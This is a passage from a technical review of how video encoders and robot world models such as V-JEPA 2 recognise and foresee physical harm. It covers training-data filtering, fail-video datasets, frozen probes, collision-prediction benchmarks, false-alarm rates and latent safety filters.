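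Having less news and sport probably also means fewer harm events, since both show people getting hurt. About 30% of the earlier dataset was US local news, and *MERLOT Reserve* aimed to include less of it because of biases such as racist crime coverage. To find new channels, it followed YouTube's recommendations from videos that were neither news nor sport. It estimates that the resulting pool was 11% news and 5% sport, with 20% how-to videos and another 20% of people chatting.

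One step may have had the opposite effect. The team downloaded more videos from channels that seemed to show varied objects and actions, and fewer from channels full of slideshows, and harm events can only occur where something is happening. They also excluded channels that seemed likely to be racist or sexist, but the questionnaire they used to judge this didn't ask about violence or injury.

HowTo100M, the source with the largest share of examples, probably contains few accidents because someone who drops a bowl while filming a tutorial can film that part again.

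### Retrieval by the middle frame

Assran and colleagues then filtered YT-Temporal-1B a second time. They split the videos into scenes and discarded any shorter than four seconds, which left 316 million scenes. An image encoder turned the middle frame of each scene into an embedding, and they grouped these embeddings into 1.5 million clusters of similar images. They embedded the clips of four target datasets in the same way and assigned each clip to the nearest cluster. The targets were Kinetics, Something-Something, COIN (instructional videos) and EPIC-Kitchens (people cooking, filmed from their own point of view). They kept only the clusters that received at least one target clip, which left about 210,000 clusters containing 115 million scenes.

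Training does not draw on the surviving clusters equally. The weight of cluster $c$ is

$$w_c = \sum_{d} w_d\,\frac{N_{d,c}}{N_d},$$

where $N_{d,c}$ is the number of clips from target dataset $d$ that fell into the cluster, $N_d$ is the size of that dataset and $w_d$ is its weight. Kinetics has a weight of 0.7, Something-Something and COIN have 0.125 each, and EPIC-Kitchens has 0.05. A cluster that attracted 1% of the Kinetics clips and nothing else would supply 0.7% of the examples from YT-Temporal-1B.

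Because the comparison uses only the middle frame of a scene, it mostly selects for places and objects. If a glass slides off a counter in the last two seconds, the middle frame looks like any other picture of a glass on a counter. The filter keeps or drops the scene depending on whether the target datasets contain similar counters, so it is roughly neutral toward sudden events in kitchens, workshops and sports grounds.

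The filtering is less neutral when the middle frame shows harm, such as a person lying on the floor beside a ladder. That clip is kept only if its cluster also contains a target clip, and few target clips show accidents. Because Kinetics is weighted heavily, the selection also reflects the search used to build Kinetics, which was bad at finding dropped plates.

Assran and colleagues judged the filter by accuracy on ordinary recognition tasks. For a smaller version of the model trained on YT-Temporal-1B alone, filtering raised average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. With the full mixture, the unfiltered version did slightly better on Something-Something, the benchmark with the most spills and falls, at 73.3% against 72.8%. That difference is too small to conclude that the filter discards useful examples of spills and falls. A direct test would be to label a few thousand random scenes each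 from before and after filtering and compare the rates of harm.

### Content moderation

Kinetics, HowTo100M and YT-Temporal-1B all come from YouTube, which removes some graphic violence and age-restricts more. Dataset builders can only download what remains. Developers of video generators also have a reason to exclude violent footage from training, because a generator trained on gore can produce it.

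These moderation rules concern people much more than objects. Platforms have no reason to remove a video of a smashed plate, but they may remove one of a hand caught in a machine within hours. Moderation probably has little effect on the amount of property damage in internet video but makes serious injuries much scarcer. Milder injuries that audiences find funny stay up, so the injuries in an encoder's training data may be the ones people get up from.

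Researchers could estimate part of the effect from Kinetics, because it records the address of every clip and many clips have since disappeared. Smaira and colleagues found that 11% of the training clips in the first edition were no longer available by October 2020. They mention users deleting videos or making them private, which has nothing to do with violence. But if "punching person" and "faceplanting" had lost clips much faster than "knitting", moderation would be a likely cause. This comparison would understate the effect, because videos that YouTube removed before the search for clips could never have entered Kinetics.

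### Fail videos and the Oops! dataset

In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) gathered 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in total, from YouTube channels that compile "fail" videos and show little except accidents. Like people who worry about robots, they argued that action datasets are biased towards success because the people in them are usually competent.

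Software cut the compilations into separate scenes and discarded any shorter than three seconds or longer than 30. Paid annotators then labelled all of the test clips and some of the training clips, marking the moment when things began to go wrong. Three people labelled each of these clips, and their answers typically differed by about half a second. That precision makes the dataset useful for training and testing encoders, because the footage before the mark shows what an accident looks like while it is still avoidable.

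Fifty hours is about 0.003% of YT-Temporal-1B, but hours are a poor measure of influence on training here too. If V-JEPA 2's mixture had included Oops! and sampled each of its clips as often as a Something-Something clip, Oops! would have supplied about 0.7% of all examples. The 21 classes of staged accidents supply about 0.45%.

Clips in Oops! are labelled for unintentional action, which doesn't always involve harm. The failures include social errors and bad planning, so a clip may show someone missing a ball or embarrassing themselves. To count harm events, labellers would need to review a random sample with a guide like the one for robot recordings. Annotators also answered "what was the goal?" and "what went wrong?" for many of the clips, so an assessor could speed up the count by searching those answers for "broke" or "spilled". This is hardly possible with DROID's failures.

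*Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) used the answers to sort clips into 44 kinds of goal and 30 kinds of mishap. It dropped unclear cases and every class with fewer than 15 clips, leaving about 2,100 of the original roughly 7,800 clips. The remaining set is easier to train on but lacks the rarest accidents, which are the hardest to find elsewhere.

The selection of the clips in Oops! limits what a robot can learn from them:

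- Amateurs filmed them, usually with a person at the centre of the picture. The view from a robot's wrist camera, with a gripper and a mug filling the frame, is very different.
- Somebody was already filming, often because a stunt was under way. Accidents during dull work, such as unloading a dishwasher, are less likely to have a camera pointed at them.
- The channels chose clips for entertainment. That favours falls and splashes over burns, crushed fingers and slow leaks, and it leaves out most serious injuries.
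- Almost every clip contains a failure. A model trained on Oops! alone could learn that shaky footage of a trampoline always ends badly.

The timing of the accidents is also artificial. The compilers presumably trimmed each clip to get to the accident quickly, and half of the clips in Oops! last less than eight seconds. Epstein and colleagues also removed clips in which the failure came at the very beginning or end, since that usually meant the software had cut the scene in the wrong place. A model can therefore predict when an accident will happen better than chance just by learning that it tends to come some way into the clip. A kitchen robot, by contrast, may work for weeks before anything breaks. A fair test of prediction would cut the clips at random points and mix in uneventful footage of the same activities.

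A popular accident could also appear more than once in Oops!, or in both Oops! and YT-Temporal-1B. An encoder would then be tested on clips it had already seen in training. Smaira and colleagues had to remove duplicates from Kinetics because the same clip can appear in several compilations.

### Base rates from continuous recording

A collection of accident videos, such as dashcam collisions, can't show how common accidents are, because nobody recorded the uneventful hours around them. Measuring a base rate requires recording continuously and then counting the accidents.

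Traffic researchers have done this in naturalistic driving studies, such as SHRP 2 in the United States. Volunteers drive for months in cars fitted with cameras and sensors that record ordinary journeys as well as dangerous ones. Analysts search the recordings for crashes and near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a crash, and divide the counts by the miles or hours driven. Near-crashes correspond closely to near misses as defined here, and give analysts many more events to study than crashes alone.

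Their rates apply to cars and are of little use for kitchens, but the same method would work there. Some suitable footage of homes already exists. *MERLOT Reserve* describes EPIC-Kitchens as 700 unscripted and untrimmed videos of people cooking. Labellers could count everything in them that breaks, spills or burns, and everything that nearly does.

The rule of three applies to hours of video as well as to episodes, as long as harm events occur at random. If 100 hours of cooking video showed no breakages, the breakage rate would be below about three per 100 hours, with 95% confidence. The true rate in homes might be somewhat higher, since people may take more care when they know they are being filmed.

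An assessor could use a figure like that to check whether internet video under-represents harm at all. Suppose that cooks broke something once in 50 hours, and that labellers found one breakage in every 200 hours of cooking scenes from YT-Temporal-1B. The dataset would then show breakage at a quarter of its natural rate, and it would be worth finding out which filter was responsible. If the two rates matched, the filters would not have lowered the breakage rate overall, and loosening them would add few extra breakages per hour. The engineer would then have to over-sample the breakages already in the data or deliberately collect more.

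## Testing whether an encoder represents harm

A count of harm events in the pretraining data measures an encoder's exposure to harm, but the encoder may not have learned to represent it. The usual test is a frozen probe, a small classifier trained to tell harm from no harm using only the encoder's embeddings, while the encoder's weights stay fixed.

To run a full test, an assessor collects harm clips and closely matching harmless clips from one source and trains the probe on some of them. The assessor then compares the probe's score with the scores of a fine-tuned encoder and an encoder with random weights. The last step is to test the probe on kinds of harm missing from its training.

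### Collecting matched clips

A probe will use any difference between the two groups of clips. If the harm clips come from YouTube and the harmless ones from a laboratory, it can score well just by recognising the laboratory. Encoders make such differences easy to detect. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) combines staged videos, footage of real accidents and model-generated videos of people falling and doing everyday things. In plots of the frozen embeddings from three encoders, the staged, real and generated videos formed largely separate clusters.

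Both groups should therefore come from the same source, ideally in pairs. For example, one clip could show a gripper nudging a glass off a worktop and the glass shattering, while the other shows the same glass falling from the same worktop onto a folded towel. Some harmless clips should also be dramatic, or the probe can succeed by detecting fast movement. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) tested a video model on dashcam clips that stop shortly before a collision. The test measured AUC, the chance that a random collision clip scores higher than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was about 0.8 over all clips, but 0.64 against only the hardest safe clips, which showed busy scenes.

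A probe can also rely on timing instead of harm. *FailPatch* (2026) trains probes to distinguish clips from before and after a robot's attempt goes wrong. The clips share the same room, camera and objects, but the failure clips always come later in the attempt, so the probe may partly be detecting how far the task has progressed. Adding clips from equally late in successful attempts would remove that shortcut. Zhou handled a similar problem by giving each safe video a made-up event time and cutting its clips relative to that time.

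The label guide also has to specify whose harm counts. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, re-examined three public collections of accident videos and found that the car carrying the camera was not involved in 40% to 92% of the accidents. Similarly, a kitchen robot's video might show somebody in the background dropping a plate. That is a harm event, but a probe meant to warn a robot about its own actions should not be trained to flag it.

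All clips from one video must go into either the probe's training set or its test set. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognising the setting, such as a particular kitchen, instead of the harm. With 100 harm clips and 100 harmless ones in the test set, an AUC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of about ±0.07. This is precise enough to distinguish a useful encoder from a useless one, but not to rank two good encoders.

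### Probing the frozen encoder

The simplest probe is linear. It averages the embeddings $z_i$ of a clip's $P$ patches and takes a weighted sum of the result:

$$s = w^\top\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} z_i\Big) + b$$

Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, so that harm clips get higher scores $s$. A classifier this simple can do little processing of its own, so if it does well, the information in the embeddings is readily usable.

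A low score is harder to interpret, partly because averaging dilutes small events. V-JEPA 2 turns 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels into 2,048 patches, so a chipped rim that shows up in eight of them makes up only 0.4% of the average. An attentive probe learns which patches to weight more heavily. In its basic form, it replaces the equal weights $1/P$ with

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top z_i/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{j}\exp(q^\top z_j/\sqrt{D})},$$

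where $q$ is a list of numbers that the probe learns and $D$ is the length of each embedding, 1,024 in this case. If the attentive probe succeeds where the linear one fails, the information is present but hard to read out.

If both fail, the information may be absent, although a failed probe can't prove that. The assessor can check more directly by measuring the distance between the embeddings of the harmful and harmless clips in each matched pair, and comparing it with the distance between two takes of the same harmless event. If, over many pairs, the harmful and harmless clips are no farther apart than the two takes, a more elaborate probe is unlikely to help.

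Probing several of the encoder's layers is worthwhile because some information is clearest in the middle layers. In Zhou's 12-layer model, a linear probe distinguished approaching from receding motion best at the fifth layer, with an AUC of 0.88. The probe's AUC for predicting a collision rose from 0.69 at the first layer to 0.81 at the last. Zhou had already fine-tuned the model on collisions, so these figures don't show what pretraining alone provides. The assessor should choose the best layer using different clips from those used for the final score, since the best of many layers will score well partly by luck.

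### Comparing with a fine-tuned encoder

BADAS, a model that predicts collisions from dashcam video, provides the clearest published comparison of frozen and fine-tuned encoders on harm. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained it to recognise when the car carrying the camera will soon crash or avoid a crash only by an emergency manoeuvre. Its positive examples therefore include near misses as well as harm events.

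They placed three classifiers on V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained each one both with the encoder frozen and with it fine-tuned. The scores below are average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks real events above non-events. A random ranking has an AP of about the share of real events in the test set, which is about 0.5 if the set is balanced.

| Classifier | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
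|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.707 | 0.928 |
| Attentive probe with linear head | 0.782 | 0.929 |
| Attentive probe with three-layer network | 0.771 | 0.939 |

The frozen encoder holds some information about coming collisions, and an attentive probe can use more of it than a linear head can. Enlarging the classifier further didn't help, but fine-tuning the encoder raised even the linear head's score to 0.928. If chance was 0.5, the best frozen probe's gain over chance was just under two-thirds of the best fine-tuned model's gain. The remaining information was probably missing from the frozen embeddings, or stored in a form that a small classifier could not learn to use.

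Fine-tuning tests whether the clips contain enough information to do better. The fine-tuned score is weak evidence of what the encoder learned in pretraining, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. If fine-tuning also fails, there may be too few labelled clips, or the harm may not be visible on camera, as with the wax in Kim and colleagues' hotplate experiment.

All six authors work for Nexar, the dashcam company that supplied the videos, and one version of BADAS is a commercial product. They don't say which clips the scores in the table come from. On Nexar's test set, AP was 0.86 for the public version, trained on 1,500 videos, and 0.91 for the commercial version, trained on 40,000. In *FLaRA*, Caselli, Trinci and colleagues (2026) tested the public version independently and got 0.852, which supports at least the 0.86 figure.

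### Comparing with random weights

Even an untrained network passes on some information about brightness and movement, so a probe can beat chance without pretraining. The assessor should train the same probe on an encoder with the same design but random weights, and attribute only the difference between the two scores to pretraining.

Early results on Oops!, the collection of fail videos, show how large this effect can be. In 2019, Epstein and colleagues trained networks to label one-second clips as intentional action, unintentional action, or the transition between them. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

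| Pretraining | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Guessing a video's playback speed | 53.4% | 61.6% |
| Labelled actions in Kinetics | 53.6% | 64.0% |

With a linear probe, the best self-supervised network scored 20 percentage points above chance, but a network with random weights scored 15 points above chance. Comparing the pretrained network only with chance would therefore make the contribution of pretraining look nearly four times as large as it was. A simple measure of how much the picture moved, which used no encoder, scored 44%.

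Epstein and colleagues also asked the networks to find the moment when each failure began. Always guessing the middle of the video was accurate to within a second 53% of the time, which beat two of the three self-supervised methods. The best network, pretrained on Kinetics labels and then fine-tuned, reached 76%, and people agreed with each other 88% of the time. In a separate breakdown by cause, the networks did worst on accidents with environmental causes such as ice, on sudden interventions such as a swooping bird, and on cases that required knowledge, such as that fire is hot, which a kitchen robot would need to know.

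A later method appeared to close much of the gap. In *Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction*, Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall (2022) pretrained a network on the fail videos themselves and reached 60.9% with a linear probe. The network had to give neighbouring clips similar embeddings and tell which of two clips came first in the video. Training on the ordering task alone gave 60.0%. But fail videos nearly always run from things going well to things going badly, so putting two clips in order is close to identifying which one shows the accident. The network may have learned the usual order of events in fail videos more than what accidents look like.

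These networks are much smaller than V-JEPA 2, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but a control with random weights is still needed. Neither Goldshmidt and colleagues nor Caselli and colleagues report one, so it is unclear how much of the frozen encoder's 0.707 comes from pretraining.

With all the comparisons in hand, an assessor can usually narrow down the problem:

| Result on matched clips | Likely explanation | Next step |
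|---|---|---|
| Linear probe does well, and much better than with random weights | Readily usable | Test on new kinds of harm |
| Only the attentive probe does well | Present but hard to read out | Use an attentive classifier |
| Both probes fail, fine-tuning works | Absent from the frozen embedding, or nearly so | Fine-tune, or add a second encoder |
| Everything fails, but people can label the clips | Too few examples, or too low a resolution or frame rate | Collect more clips or change the input |
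| People can't label the clips either | Not visible | Add a sensor |

### Kinds of harm left out of training

A probe may pass these tests and still recognise only the kinds of accident it was trained on. To check for this, the assessor trains the probe without clips of one kind of harm, such as spills, and then tests it on those clips. The assessor repeats this for burns, breakages and other kinds of harm.

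Goldshmidt and colleagues did something close to this with the public version of BADAS. They compared recall, the share of real events the model detects, across types of other party in the collision. Recall was highest for cars, a little lower for trucks and buses, noticeably lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and much lower again for animals. They attribute the drop to the absence of such cases from the training data. The model therefore missed a larger share of the events involving the people most easily hurt, even though its overall score looked good.

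They measured recall at a fixed threshold, counting an event as detected only if the model scored it at least 0.85. Recall can fall at a fixed threshold even if the model still ranks dangerous clips above safe ones. When Zhou switched off half of the units in part of a network, accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 0.71 to 0.58, while AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. A new threshold restored most of the lost accuracy. An assessor should therefore report AP or AUC for each kind of harm alongside recall, because a badly placed threshold is much easier to fix than an encoder that doesn't represent cyclists.

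An encoder test built entirely from staged harm, such as mugs that researchers dropped on purpose, could mislead about real harm, so staged harm needs its own check. Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on each of seven datasets of staged falls. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of falls detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Scores ranged from 73 to 100 on staged falls from the same dataset, but from 14 to 59 on real falls from the Oops! dataset. Training on eight staged datasets together raised the score on real falls to 61, but a large gap remained.

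The same experiments included two general-purpose vision-language models with no special training. They detected real falls about as well as the fine-tuned models, but on one staged dataset they labelled at least 95% of the people who had fallen as lying down rather than fallen. A person who has fallen and a person who has lain down can look identical in a single frame. A test should include clips that begin after the harm has happened, because a robot may enter a room and find someone already on the floor.

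### Reading harm from a predicted embedding

A planner bases its decisions on predicted embeddings, which may have lost information that was present in the observed ones. FLaRA, the system that Caselli and colleagues built on V-JEPA 2, tests this for traffic. The encoder processes two seconds of dashcam video, a predictor forecasts the embedding of the next two seconds, and an attentive probe classifies only the forecast. During training, the system minimises

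$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ penalises wrong classifications and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises differences between the forecast and the embedding of what really happened. Caselli and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10. They trained the predictor, the probe and only the last block of the encoder, all on Nexar's videos, and then tested the system on three other datasets as well. The table gives AP, with chance calculated as the share of real events.

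| Test set | Chance | All frozen except the probe | Fine-tuned, observed frames only | Full FLaRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 0.50 | 0.804 | 0.862 | 0.866 |
| DAD | 0.04 | 0.225 | 0.358 | 0.673 |
| DADA-2000 | 0.66 | 0.902 | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| DoTA | 0.89 | 0.979 | 0.984 | 0.988 |

The frozen forecast already contained a good deal of usable information. Fine-tuning added only about six points on Nexar, compared with 16 in BADAS, but the two experiments differed in their probes, their evaluation procedures and how much of the encoder was fine-tuned. All of these choices affect the gap between frozen and fine-tuned scores, so the gap isn't a fixed measure of how much information an encoder contains.

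The chance column shows when a high AP is no better than random. On DoTA, an older model called DSTA had an AP of 0.891, exactly what a random ranking would get, and an AUC of 0.48.

The most striking gain is on DAD, but that test set has only 13 accidents among 314 clips, so ranking one or two of them higher could change the AP considerably. The public version of BADAS scored 0.66 on DAD in Goldshmidt and colleagues' evaluation and 0.489 in Caselli and colleagues', so a difference of that size can come from the evaluation procedure alone.

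Results on DAD also show why an assessor should report both AP and AUC. Without the forecasting penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$, FLaRA had a higher AUC than the version that used only observed frames (0.88 against 0.81) but a lower AP (0.256 against 0.358). AUC counts every pair of an accident clip and a safe clip equally, while AP depends heavily on the top of the ranking. An accident ranked below 15 of the 301 safe clips still ranks above 95% of them, but anyone working down the list meets 15 false alarms first.

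Forecasting seems to help more when the event is further away. On Nexar clips cut half a second before the event, FLaRA's AUC was 1.3 points higher than BADAS's, and on clips cut 1.5 seconds before, it was 5.4 points higher. FLaRA's reported warning times are less convincing, because the average includes very low alarm thresholds, at which almost anything sets off an alarm. Its alarms came on average 3.7 seconds before the event, although people first recognised the danger only 1.9 seconds before. Caselli and colleagues treat this as early detection, but Goldshmidt and colleagues argue that implausibly early warnings often turn out to be false alarms in use.

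FLaRA's predictor also doesn't take actions as input. It forecasts how traffic will develop, but a robot needs to predict what will happen if it pulls harder on the drawer.

### Prediction error as a substitute for labels

Labelling harm is slow, and an alternative is to use a model's prediction errors to find unusual clips. A predictive model should make larger errors on events unlike those in its training data, so accidents might stand out. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea on driving video. They froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a small predictor on unlabelled clips from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. The predictor received the embedding of a clip with half of its patches blanked out and had to estimate the embedding of the intact clip. They then ranked clips by the size of the error, from largest to smallest.

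The predictor was meant to find clips worth a person's attention, such as those showing reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres, so the labels cover more than harm. In one test, all 32 routine clips came from nuScenes, while 22 of the 32 notable clips came from Waymo and BDD100K. The predictor's average precision was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for chance. In another test, all 83 clips came from nuScenes and 20 of them were notable. The same predictor scored 0.29, compared with 0.24 for chance.

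The high score came from a confound. Most of the notable clips came from unfamiliar datasets with different cameras and colours, so any score that rose on unfamiliar footage would rank them near the top. Prediction error rose on this footage, separating Waymo and BDD100K from nuScenes with an AUC of 0.965. Within nuScenes, training on about five times as much video left AP at 0.28, and a predictor with random weights scored 0.30.

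A supervised probe on the same embeddings reached 0.50 on the nuScenes test, so the encoder held relevant information that prediction error missed. Six of the probe's ten highest-ranked clips were notable, compared with three of ten for prediction error. With only 20 notable clips, the size of this advantage is uncertain. The probe's AUC was 0.66, plus or minus roughly 0.14, and a method that measured only each clip's distance from its nearest neighbours got 0.63. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend drawing both notable and routine clips from every dataset, and reporting a supervised probe's results to show what performance the embeddings could support.

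Surprise and harm are different properties, and this problem would remain even with better data. For example, a new tablecloth is surprising but harmless, whereas a glass sliding off a table will break even if the encoder has processed millions of staged falls and can easily predict it.

Prediction error may be more useful for catching faulty inputs. *Kepler-Encoder-v0.1* (2026) describes a robot encoder whose prediction error rises when the reported state of the robot doesn't match the camera image. The error detected out-of-range states with an AUC of 0.90, but the AUC was only 0.69 for states copied from another scene. This kind of check could catch a broken sensor before it causes an accident, but it wouldn't recognise the accident itself.

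### Few tests outside driving

Few published probes test for breakage, spills or injury outside driving. Most work on collisions uses dashcam video, probably because drivers have recorded so many crashes. There is no comparable collection of video showing kitchen accidents.

The closest test of V-JEPA 2 itself is *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026), which trained linear probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both encoders did well on camera movement, with AUCs above 0.90. On abnormal events in computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA 2 reached 0.68 and VideoMAE-v2 0.62. Both were near chance at telling possible from impossible physical events, such as one object passing through another.

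That last result is discouraging, since foreseeing damage depends on knowing that solid things collide. However, Musa and colleagues averaged over all patches and used only linear probes, so the information may be present but hard to read out. The artificial videos may also be unlike the real ones the encoders were trained on.

Robotics researchers train probes on what goes wrong, but they usually label task failure rather than harm. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), for example, "failed" means that something went wrong and left the task incomplete. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) instead trains a probe on the internal activity of a robot's policy during only successful attempts, then uses it to detect failures. Such a probe could miss damage in an attempt that otherwise succeeds.

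An assessor could start with Something-Something's clips of objects being pushed off a table or almost off it, excluding any used to pretrain V-JEPA 2. These would show whether the encoder distinguishes a fall from a near miss, but not whether it recognises damage. Testing that would require filming matched pairs of clips in which the object breaks in one and survives in the other. A few hundred cheap glasses would probably be enough for this.

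### From a test score to false alarms

Test sets usually contain far more harm than a robot will meet in use, which makes a detector look more practical than it is. If an event occurs in a share $p$ of clips, and a detector has recall $r$ and raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of harmless clips, the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the event occurs in one clip out of 10,000. In a million clips there are 100 events, and the detector finds 90 of them. It also raises 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900 clips, so about one alarm in 550 is real. On a balanced test set, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

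The same calculation applies to BADAS. In one of Goldshmidt and colleagues' experiments, the model found 94% of the events, and 79% of its alarms were real. If half of the test clips contained events, it must have raised an alarm on about a quarter of the clips without events. If one clip in 10,000 contained an event, about one alarm in 2,700 would be real, even though the model's AP in that experiment was 0.93.

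For half of the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would require the detector to process about 33,000 harmless clips without a false alarm, or 37 hours of video if each clip lasts four seconds. Neighbouring clips look much alike, so in practice the test would need more video.

False alarms matter less when a person reviews the flagged clips than when a robot acts on them. Someone searching an archive for accidents can dismiss a harmless clip in seconds, and a detector that narrows a million clips to 50,000 saves most of the work. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a robot that checks every four seconds of video and stops at each alarm would stop needlessly about once every 80 seconds.

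## Testing whether a world model foresees harm

A frozen probe tests whether an encoder can recognise harm in a clip, but a planner has to predict, before the robot moves, whether a particular movement will lead to harm. An embedding may contain all the information a probe needs to recognise a broken glass even if the predictor has never learned which movements break one.

A system can be much better at recognising harm than at foreseeing it. When Kim and colleagues had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that might hold rice, a linear probe on the embeddings of colour images recognised spills with a balanced accuracy of 99%. Yet the colour-only world model had predicted that a spill was unlikely for over half of the movements that then caused one.

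Few benchmarks test forecasts of this kind. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, reports that hardly any measure counterfactual prediction, or predicting what would have followed from a different action. Only four carry a prediction through to an executed action.

### Small objects and fast falls

V-JEPA 2's planner gives little weight to small objects. It divides each frame into 256 patches, and both its training and its choice of actions depend on a distance between embeddings that weights every patch equally. A glass that covers four patches takes up 1.6% of the frame.

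Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical prediction has an error of 1 in every patch, and that predicting an intact glass instead of a broken one raises the error to 10 in the four patches showing the glass. The average error for that frame rises only from 1 to 1.14. The rise over a whole training clip is even smaller, because only one of its 15 predictions requires foreseeing the break. In the main training objective, the predictor receives the real frames up to the one it has to predict, so once the glass has broken it can copy the pieces from the previous frame. A predictor that never foresees a break would therefore have an average error of 1.009 on that clip instead of 1. If one clip in 100 contains a break, the difference over all the training data is about 0.01%.

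The weighting also affects which plan the planner chooses, even if the predictor correctly predicts the break. With the same numbers, breaking the glass adds 36 units to a plan's distance from the goal picture. A safe plan that leaves the arm slightly out of place could add one unit in each of 40 patches, for a total of 40, so the planner would choose the plan that breaks the glass.

In real embeddings, a break may change far more than four patches, because the encoder mixes information between patches and shards spread. An assessor can check this with two matched clips, one in which the glass breaks and one in which it stays intact, by comparing the distance between their embeddings with the distance that a centimetre of arm movement produces.

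Falls are also fast compared with the frame rate. An object takes $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds to fall from a height of $h$ metres, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², so a glass that slides off a table 0.75 m high lands after 0.39 seconds. The planner's training clips have a frame every 0.25 seconds, so only one or two frames show the glass in the air. The glass falls 65 of the 75 cm in the last 0.25 seconds.

Each recorded action is just as coarse, because it contains only the net change in the gripper's position and opening between two frames. If the gripper jerks forward, knocks the glass and returns within a quarter of a second, the recorded action is close to zero.

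A higher frame rate would help, because at 15 frames a second, five or six frames would show the same fall. A separate harm classifier could also learn to weight the glass patches more heavily, although the predictor would still have to forecast them correctly.

### Replaying recorded actions

The most direct test of a forecast is to give the model a real starting image and the actions a robot took, then compare the prediction with what happened. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven video-generating models. Its 335 test recordings show two kinds of robot, and human hands, picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings fail. In one fruit recording, the real gripper closes on nothing, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

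GPT-5.5 scored outcomes by writing short statements about the real image at the end of each attempt, such as which basket an apple was in, and checking whether the generated image matched them. A separate score measures how closely the arm and objects keep to their real positions. The table gives scores out of 100 for the five models tested on the AgiBot G2 robot, whose recordings last about two minutes.

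| Model | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, whole recording | Positions, first 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 |

Every model predicted the arm better than the objects. Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89 for arm position and 45 for object position. The arm's movement follows almost directly from the commands, so a model can predict it correctly without representing contact well. In one drawer recording, the generated arm followed the real arm closely, but the generated drawer stayed open although the real drawer had closed.

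Duan and colleagues had fine-tuned all five models on 30 hours of recordings in which about 20% of the attempts failed or went badly, so the errors persisted despite a fair amount of failure data. Without a comparison model trained only on successes, nobody can tell how much worse the forecasts would have been had the models not seen those failures.

The outcome scores are only an indirect measure of how well a model foresees harm. They average over successful and failed attempts, so they don't show how often a model predicts success for an attempt that failed. A model can also get credit for fruit that nobody touched, because the scoring can include a separate statement about each fruit. The failures are mostly empty grasps, drops and spills, in tasks that weren't designed to break anything.

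V-JEPA 2's planner was not one of the seven models. It predicts embeddings instead of video, but an assessor could adapt the test to it:

1. Collect recordings that end in harm, along with their actions, and matching recordings that start from nearly the same scene and end safely.
2. Cut each recording at several points before the outcome, such as half a second, one second and two seconds. Give the predictor the frames before the cut and the actions after it.
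3. Run a harm probe on the predicted embeddings and on the embeddings of the real frames.
4. Swap the actions within each pair and repeat.

If the probe does well on the real embeddings and badly on the predicted ones, the problem is probably in the predictor. But predicted embeddings can differ from real ones in ways that cause a probe to misclassify them, so the assessor should also train a probe directly on the predictions. If swapping the actions barely changes the scores, the model is responding to the scene, such as a glass near the edge of a table, rather than to the proposed movement.

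### How a latent safety filter works

A correct forecast prevents harm only if the robot acts on it, and a learned reward model can fail to penalize damage, just as the distance to a goal picture can. A latent safety filter is a separate check that uses the world model's forecasts to override dangerous actions. It is called "latent" because it does all its calculations on the embeddings.

Nakamura and colleagues first label recorded images as failures or not. An image counts as a failure only if the harm is already visible, so labelling doesn't require judging what might have happened next. They then train a classifier $\ell$ that gives each embedding $z$ a positive number if the scene is safe and a negative number if it shows a failure.

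This classifier reacts too late, because a glass in mid-air has not broken yet. The next step is to compute which states can still avoid failure:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(z'_a)\Big\}$$

Here $z'_a$ is the embedding that the world model predicts after action $a$. Because of the maximum, $V$ is computed as if the robot will do its best from now on, and because of the minimum, $V$ reflects the worst moment along the way. If $V$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

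For example, a glass can be standing, falling or broken, with $\ell$ equal to 1, 1 and −1 respectively. Every action taken while the glass is falling leads to it breaking, so $V$ is already −1 before it breaks. When the glass is standing, a gentle pull leaves it standing and a hard pull makes it fall. Since a safe action exists, $V$ is 1 for a standing glass.

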